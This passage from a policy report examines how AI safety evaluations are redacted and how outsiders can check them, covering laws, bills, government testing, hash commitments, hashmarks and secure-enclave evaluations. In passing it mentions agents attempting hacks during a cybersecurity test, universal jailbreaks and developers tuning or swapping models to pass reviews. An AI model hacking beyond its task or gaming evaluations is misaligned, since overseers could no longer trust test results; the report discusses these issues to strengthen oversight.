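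Suppose a report says that a model's score on a hacking test doubled after the company trained it with five times as much computing power. In California, the company could cut "five times" and describe the missing figure as a trade secret about training. The state would know no more than the public. In the EU, the AI Office would read the figure and could ask whether the next model would get another fivefold increase, but the public might see a summary without the sentence and with no sign of the omission.

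The AI Office has both versions, so it is in a good position to tell whether a public summary is fair, but the chapter doesn't require it to say whether it is. It may also lack the staff to check. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and said that many more highly qualified staff were needed.

### Bills in Congress

A U.S. federal law could have developers publish documents and let a regulator see the full versions. The House referred the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and others, to committee on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The July text would require large developers to publish a framework and hire an auditor every year (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A new Commerce Department official could set procedures for redactions and standards for how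 developers must justify them. Those standards could prevent developers from giving only a label such as "confidential business information" as the reason.

The largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) says these organisations would get access to unredacted material. They would assess whether a company's safeguards are adequate, while the yearly auditor would check whether the company follows its own framework. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes another provision, which would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies.

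The July bill also defined incidents more broadly than the states do. Loss of control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt, and so would unauthorised access to its weights. OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack on Hugging Face under that definition.

| Law or code | What is public | What goes to an authority only | Who checks the cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Framework; summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Nobody routinely; the attorney general can act on misleading statements |
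| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same, with incidents due in 72 hours | Nobody routinely; a new office can make rules |
| Illinois SB 315, framework and audits from January 2028 | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of the yearly audit | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | The auditor, except for cuts to the auditor's own report |
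| EU Code of Practice | A summary of the framework and model report, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | The full model report; serious incident reports | The AI Office could compare the versions but has no stated duty to |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text, not law | Framework | Incident reports; reports on risks from models, including internal use | Licensed verifiers see unredacted material; the regulator could set standards for justifying cuts |

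Trahan has since revised the bill, and two rival bills have appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three as they stood on December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

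Officials under any of these bills would probably learn more than California's do now, especially if they worked inside the companies. That would partly answer Liam Byrne's objection to Anthropic's secrecy. But giving a regulator full access doesn't guarantee that the public can read anything, so Congress would have to require publication separately. With little effort, the regulator could also publish a short statement on whether each public version is a fair account of the full one.

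Without waiting for Congress, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Without rules on publication, the contracts between the auditors and the companies will largely determine how much of those audits the public sees.

### The pause at CAISI

Governments also test models, and they face the same decisions as companies about what to publish. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, does most of this testing. It tests models before release and has published some of its findings.

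In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order on AI, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind the instruction. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

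The instruction came amid worries that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Those worries are a reason to be careful with particular passages in a report on such a model, but they do not explain a pause on all reports. CAISI could have kept publishing conclusions while officials worked out how to handle the technical details.

A temporary pause may also have had an administrative motive. The order gave a new group work that some officials thought CAISI was already doing. The administration has not settled who is in charge, and it may not want two offices publishing different verdicts. The White House did not give Gizmodo an explanation.

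### A framework that only participants have read

The order behind the pause also called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release. Officials finished it by their August 1 deadline and went through it with selected companies that month. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, citing three people familiar with the discussions, reported that the White House would not publish the framework and would show it only to participating companies.

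The order doesn't require publication, and it says the process for measuring models' most advanced hacking abilities will be classified. The framework covers much more than those measurements, including how a company finds out whether its model falls within the scheme and which confidentiality and intellectual property rules apply to the government's access. It was unclear which "trusted partners" would get early access to the models and whether they could include foreign governments.

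Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not join the voluntary scheme because they know too little about it. Officials nevertheless told the invited firms that they planned a public event to promote the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the scheme a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Hashim and colleagues similarly argue that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect make the administration's current approach official. Keeping the rules from companies that may need a licence becomes harder to justify as the scheme gets closer to licensing.

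In September more than two dozen organisations asked the White House to release the framework. They included conservative-leaning groups, such as Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, and consumer advocates, such as Public Citizen (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They argued in their letter that the government has a "fundamental responsibility to share the parameters" of its reviews. They also warned that secrecy could entrench the largest companies, because developers of open models would not know what the government expected of them. Trahan, promoting the FRONTIER Act that month, called existing federal governance of AI "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*).

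Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already asked for the framework and its legal basis under the Freedom of Information Act, and it sued in early September to enforce the request. The government soon released 132 pages. The group gave them to the AI critic Gary Marcus, who reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that officials had greyed out nearly everything of substance. He could tell from the first page that two White House technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, were part of the discussion, but he learned almost nothing about how the government reviews a model.

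The blank pages may contain nothing dangerous. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold internal deliberations as well as classified material, and a release about a new policy is likely to include drafts and advice. The 132 pages were only a first batch. The group's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that the lawsuit would continue and that she expected to agree on a schedule for further releases very soon.

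Two months later, in early November, the administration was still refusing to release information on the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

### Criteria without the test questions

The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* sets out a security argument for keeping such a framework secret, although the administration had not made that argument publicly by September. If the framework were published, sophisticated adversaries would learn what the government checks and what it does not. For example, a hostile state that knew the reviewers tested for attacks on power grids but not on hospitals might look for help with attacking hospitals. A foreign developer could also prepare a model to look harmless on the points that the reviewers examine.

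The article also replies that officials can publish the criteria without publishing the contents of the tests, because an attacker learns little from knowing that a review exists, who conducts it, how long it takes, how a company appeals against a finding or who in government receives the results. The hacking tasks, and perhaps the list of systems they imitate, should stay secret.

The level of ability at which the government asks a company to delay a release falls between these extremes. It is useful to the public, but a developer that knows the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. That is a reason to keep the threshold from developers, yet developers, not the public, are the ones who have been briefed. Officials may have withheld the classified measurements even from developers, in which case publishing the rest of the framework would give them no new information.

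California already requires the largest developers to describe in their frameworks the thresholds at which they consider a model dangerous, and attackers can read those descriptions too. A government framework might contain more sensitive material, but officials could redact it and give reasons, as those companies do. At present nobody outside the scheme can tell how long the secret part is.

American secrecy could also reduce what European regulators see. The EU chapter lets a developer redact its report to the AI Office where a national security law requires it. If a company's test results were classified because they came from the American process, the company might have to remove them from that report. The AI Office could then lack evidence on hacking, one of the dangers it most needs to judge.

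### What Britain's institute publishes

Britain's AI Security Institute has shown for several years that a government can publish test results without publishing the questions. In May 2024 it reported on five models under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, so readers learned how well the models performed but not which companies made them. That November, the institute and CAISI's predecessor published a joint evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, covering biology, hacking, software development and the strength of the model's safeguards. Officials later told CAISI to pause reports of this kind.

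The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives a good example of a safe disclosure. Its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, in two models released six months apart. Finding one took about ten minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one. The figures show, without revealing an attack method, that safeguards had improved but experts could still get past them.

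In August 2026, the institute also disclosed the hacking attempts by agents in its own cybersecurity test. It could have withheld them to protect its reputation or Anthropic's.

Britain's institute also keeps many of its test questions and jailbreak methods private, and it doesn't issue a separate report on every model it tests. When it combines results or replaces models' names with labels such as "Green", readers can follow the industry's progress but cannot hold a particular company to account, which benefits developers with poor safeguards.

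The institute also has no regulation to enforce, so it depends on companies to give it access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model for testing in September 2026, and that the refusal raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. Semafor gives no reason for the refusal, so the case is not evidence that openness drove the company away. But if more developers dealt only with Washington, the public would lose British test results, many of which are published, and would depend on a government that has not published its rules.

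## How outsiders can check a claim without reading the secret

Most readers of a redacted safety review will never see the full version, even if a regulator does, but they can still check some claims about it. Cryptographers can prove that a document has not changed since a certain date, or that a test ran as described. Courts and archives can show the secret text to someone with the power to release it.

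### A fingerprint of a secret document

A hash function is a public formula that turns any file into a short code of fixed length. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different code. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the code to the file, or to find two files with the same code. An author who publishes the code of a secret document has made a hash commitment. If the author releases the document later, anyone can compute its code and compare it with the published one.

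Suppose an evaluator's secret conclusion is "The overall risk is high." The evaluator hashes that sentence and publishes the resulting code, say 7c1e…90ab (invented, and much shorter than a real one). If the developer later claims that the evaluator wrote "moderate", the evaluator can publish the sentence, and readers can hash it and compare the codes.

But a reader can hash the same sentence with "low", "moderate" and "high" in a fraction of a second and see which code matches, without waiting for the evaluator to reveal the answer. The evaluator therefore has to add random data to the sentence before hashing it, and publish that data only when it reveals the sentence. If the random data is 128 bits long, it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years.

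If a redacted version of a report is public, even a long report needs random data added before it is hashed. Otherwise, if the only redaction is a name, an attacker can insert each plausible name into the public text and hash the result until it matches the published hash. The evaluator could also hash each removed passage separately, with its own random number, to be able to reveal one passage later without revealing the others.

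Anthropic used hash commitments in April 2026 when it announced Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) therefore described some of them without naming the software, and published 15 hashes of flaw reports and working exploits. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. They concede that a hash proves nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty", so readers have to take the contents on trust until the documents come out.

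Anthropic now does this on a much larger scale. Its public ledger held 7,349 hashes on November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026). By then the company had reported 5,087 flaws to software maintainers, who to its knowledge had patched 629 of them. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that each hashed document includes a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it and severity ratings. The listed contents include no random number, but a detailed technical description is much harder to guess than a risk rating.

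The "date committed" in the ledger comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that the hash was listed by the day someone other than Anthropic saved a copy of the page.

A dishonest author could also publish hashes of three reports, rating the risk low, moderate and high, and later reveal only the convenient one. Anthropic never removes a hash from its ledger, so the hashes of the other two would remain visible. But if the company withdraws an entry before revealing it, readers see only the hash, the date and the fact that it was withdrawn, not the reason.

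Evaluators could use hash commitments for redacted reports with almost no effort. If METR published a hash of its unredacted November assessment, and Liam Byrne's committee in the British Parliament later received a confidential copy, the committee could confirm that nobody had altered the text since then.

### Testing knowledge without printing the answers

Hashes can also hide the answers to a test. An answer key for questions about biological weapons would itself be dangerous. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions in plain text and the answers only as hashes. Experts write questions and hash their own answers, then answer each other's questions and hash those answers too. An auditor compares the hashes, drops the questions the experts disagree on and publishes the rest, without seeing a readable answer. A developer can then put the questions to its model, hash the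 replies and count the matches.

The experts cannot add secret random data here, because the developer has to be able to compute the same hash. Anyone can therefore try to guess the answers. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function, which can be set to take about a minute per guess on one processor core. An attacker with a list of 10,000 chemicals would then need about a week per question on one core, but only ten minutes on a thousand cores. A capable AI model could speed this up by ranking the likeliest answers first.

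The method works only for obscure answers that all experts would write in exactly the same way, such as the standard name of a chemical. This excludes most practical skills, such as working out why an experiment failed.

A more basic objection is that the questions can be dangerous even without the answers. A question about which substance overcomes a particular obstacle in making a weapon reveals that the obstacle exists and that someone has overcome it. The experts could hide the question among many irrelevant ones, but an informed attacker might pick it out, and some questions would be unsafe to publish even when hidden this way.

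Hashmarks also do little to reassure a sceptical public. The developer runs the test itself and can report whatever score it likes, and Bricman acknowledges that the protocol does nothing to ensure the developer's honesty.

### A locked computer for the model and the test

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read it. The chip contains a secret key from the factory, which it uses to sign a hash of the software running inside the enclave. This signed statement, called an attestation, lets people remotely check which program will handle their data before they send any.

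On August 27, 2026, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced that Google had used an enclave to let outsiders test one of its models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with secret questions. The testers were the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and Singapore's AI safety institute. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the procedure:

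1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a test, and one of them starts an enclave.
2. Both check the attestation.
3. The developer sends in the model, and the evaluator sends in the questions. Each also sends the code it needs.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out if the software can confirm that those parts use only approved operations that send nothing outside.
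5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whomever they have chosen.

AVERI drew its questions from a reserve that no model had ever processed, covering subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. OpenMined, whose software coordinated the tests, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could not see the questions or the responses, and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. An evaluator could use the same method to ask dangerous questions without giving the developer a copy to train its model on afterwards.

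The pilot fell short of the full procedure. Google's engineers thought it would take too much work to run the model without any proprietary code, so the evaluators could not inspect all the code that handled their questions. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Google also hosted the enclave and ran the service that verified the attestation. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker do not collude, but here the cloud provider was also the company the evaluators were hiding their questions from. Trask and colleagues, who include staff from Google and both evaluators, report these limits.

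Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest enclave protections from three chipmakers. The attacker places a cheap device between a memory chip and its slot and takes control of the operating system. The need for physical access protects against a distant hacker, but not against a dishonest developer that owns the data centre.

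Mistakes in the surrounding software can be as serious. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the enclave system that WhatsApp uses to run AI on private messages and found 28 problems, eight of them high-severity (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). In one, the system loaded some settings after the chip had taken its fingerprint of the software, so a malicious insider could have added code without changing the attestation.

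An accurate test result can still mislead if the developer submits a safer model than the one it sells. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect this. An enclave signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, the test and the score, and publishes it in a public log. People who later use the model through another enclave can check that it is the one that got that score.

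One prototype ran a small open model at about 22 times the cost of ordinary graphics chips. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing needed on newer hardware at less than 5%, and found that legal agreements and code review were now the main burden. But the largest models need many linked machines, and nobody had yet tried such a test across linked machines.

An enclave can show that a particular test produced a particular score, but not that the questions were good or that the model performed as well as it could. It is also of little use for judging a manager's decision. A supervised room serves a similar purpose for documents. Government statistics offices have long let researchers study confidential records in such rooms, and staff check the results before researchers take them out. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of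 an audit team, on the developer's premises.

### Custodians and advocates

A hash cannot restore a document that its owner has destroyed. In 2005 the CIA destroyed 92 videotapes of interrogations, so investigators could no longer compare the agency's written accounts with what the tapes showed. A second copy held by someone else would have prevented this. California requires developers to keep their unredacted safety documents, but the developers hold those documents themselves.

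A government AI institute or an auditor could hold a copy of the full safety review. Its agreement with the developer would have to list the events that allow it to hand the copy over, such as a court order, a request from a legislature or a fixed date. Otherwise it would probably ask the developer's permission first, and the copy would add little.

Each extra copy of the file could also be stolen. To reduce that risk, the custodian can encrypt the file and split the key among five people, so that opening it takes at least three of them. If the evaluator published a hash of the file when depositing it, anyone who opens it later can confirm that the text is the same.

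Someone also has to argue for releasing redacted passages. The developer wants them kept secret, the evaluator may be reluctant to object if it wants to be invited back, and the public cannot argue about passages it has not read. Some courts use cleared advocates, lawyers who may read the secret material and oppose the government in closed hearings. The US surveillance court used to hear mostly from the government, but since 2015 it has been able to appoint outside experts to do something similar in new or significant cases.

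In the MI5 case, the BBC's special advocates got misleading answers, although a BBC journalist had recorded one of the calls. Once British special advocates have read the secret material, they generally need the court's permission to discuss the case with their client, which makes it harder for advocate and client to combine what they know.

An advocate might do better at challenging redactions in an AI review, where the dispute is often about how a competitor could use a fact. For the November assessment, an advocate could have asked what a rival would gain from each passage Anthropic cut and proposed vaguer wording. Anthropic could still have refused, because nobody had the power to overrule it.

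### Appeals and expiry dates

The best evidence that appeals work comes from the US Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which began work in 1996. Members of the public can ask an agency to declassify a document, and if the agency refuses both the request and an internal appeal, they can take the case to the panel. Its members are senior officials from the main national security departments and the National Archives. According to government counts, in its first two decades the panel released at least some additional text in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the documents it decided.

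That rate is remarkable for a panel made up largely of officials from the agencies that keep the secrets. It shows that two reviews inside an agency often leave cuts that knowledgeable outsiders consider unnecessary. It does not show that most classified text is wrongly classified, because people appeal only when they care about a document and suspect that the agency cut too much, and some of the secrets were old by the time the panel read them. The panel is also slow, and many people have waited years for a decision.

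AI has no such panel, but *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Five to seven academics and staff of national AI institutes would read evidence that is too sensitive to publish. They could overrule the authors if the material did not warrant secrecy, and would publish a statement on whether the evidence was adequate. They would act as the certifying reader in the economists' models of disclosure.

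If even the panel could not see the evidence, the authors would have to weaken their claim. They could mention a restricted test as background, but could not use it to support a claim that a model was below a danger threshold. Developers could adopt this rule in their own reports without waiting for a panel. A pilot would cover at most five papers a year, partly because the conference lacks secure facilities. Vishwarupe and colleagues worry that the few qualified reviewers are often close to the companies, so they would exclude anyone who had worked with a paper's authors in the past five years.

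An expiry date makes release the default, so nobody has to appeal. Under President Obama's 2009 order, US officials must set a declassification date for each new secret, normally no more than 25 years away. Records of historical value lose their protection automatically at 25 years unless an exemption applies, such as the one for human sources.

Congress set a stricter deadline for releasing records on the assassination of President Kennedy. A 1992 law required full publication by October 2017 unless the president certified that a passage would still do harm. It also created a board of five outsiders who could order agencies to release documents, subject only to the president's veto. President Trump and then President Biden repeatedly postponed some of the releases. When Trump published most of the remainder in March 2025, the files exposed the Social Security numbers of hundreds of people,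 some of them still alive. Documents due for release on a set date therefore need a final check for the few passages that still deserve protection.

In AI, 25 years would be far too long to withhold most details. Anthropic's 135-day limit for software flaws is closer to the right length.

### Redactions that leak

Some redactions fail by accident. The crudest mistake is to draw a black box over words but leave them in the file. In January 2019, lawyers for Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman in the 2016 election, filed a court document redacted this way. Journalists copied the blacked-out lines, pasted them elsewhere and learned that prosecutors had accused Manafort of lying about sharing polling data with an associate.

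Deleting the words may not be enough either. In most fonts an "m" is wider than an "i", so the gap left by a deleted name is almost exactly as wide as the name. PDF files also record letter positions far more finely than the eye can see, and some word processors shift letters by tiny amounts that depend on the hidden text. An attacker can take a list of names, compute the spacing each would produce and keep the ones that fit.

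Maxwell Bland, Anushya Iyer and Kirill Levchenko examined 11 popular redaction tools in *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022) and found that all of them leaked information about the hidden text. They also recovered the text behind hundreds of real redactions, including some in inspectors' reports and in documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. The method works on names and other short passages with a limited number of possibilities, but it would not recover a missing page.

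In a safety review, the names of pathogens, suppliers and employees would be the short redactions easiest to guess from the spacing left on the page. Publishing a hash of the full version without added random data would increase the risk, because a reader could use the spacing to narrow the list of possible names and the hash to confirm the right one. An editor can prevent the spacing leak by replacing every redaction with a marker of one fixed length, or with a bracketed summary, and then laying out the page again from scratch.

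### What each device can establish

| Device | Does the document exist? | Is it unchanged? | Are its claims true? | Are the cuts justified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash commitment | Yes, once the author reveals it | Yes, once the author reveals it | No | No |
| Hashmark | Not applicable | The answer key is fixed | Only for whoever runs the test | No |
| Secure enclave | Yes, for the test and its result | Yes, if the hardware and software hold | Only that the test gave this score | No |
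| Third-party custody | Yes | Yes, if the custodian is honest or a hash exists | No | No |
| Cleared advocate | Yes | No | Can challenge them, with limited outside facts | Can argue, but not decide |
| Judge or panel | Yes | No | Only if the case requires it | Yes |
| Expiry date | Yes, on release | Only with an earlier hash | Everyone can examine them, but late | Everyone can judge, but late |

Software cannot determine whether a passage would help an attacker or a rival, so people have to judge. METR came close to doing this in 2025, when it assessed whether Anthropic's redactions were justified, but it could only give an opinion.

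These methods are more useful together. An evaluator could publish a hash of its report on the day it finishes and leave the full version with a custodian, and a panel could hear appeals against redactions that have not yet expired. But none of these methods would reveal a document that the developer never gave the evaluator.
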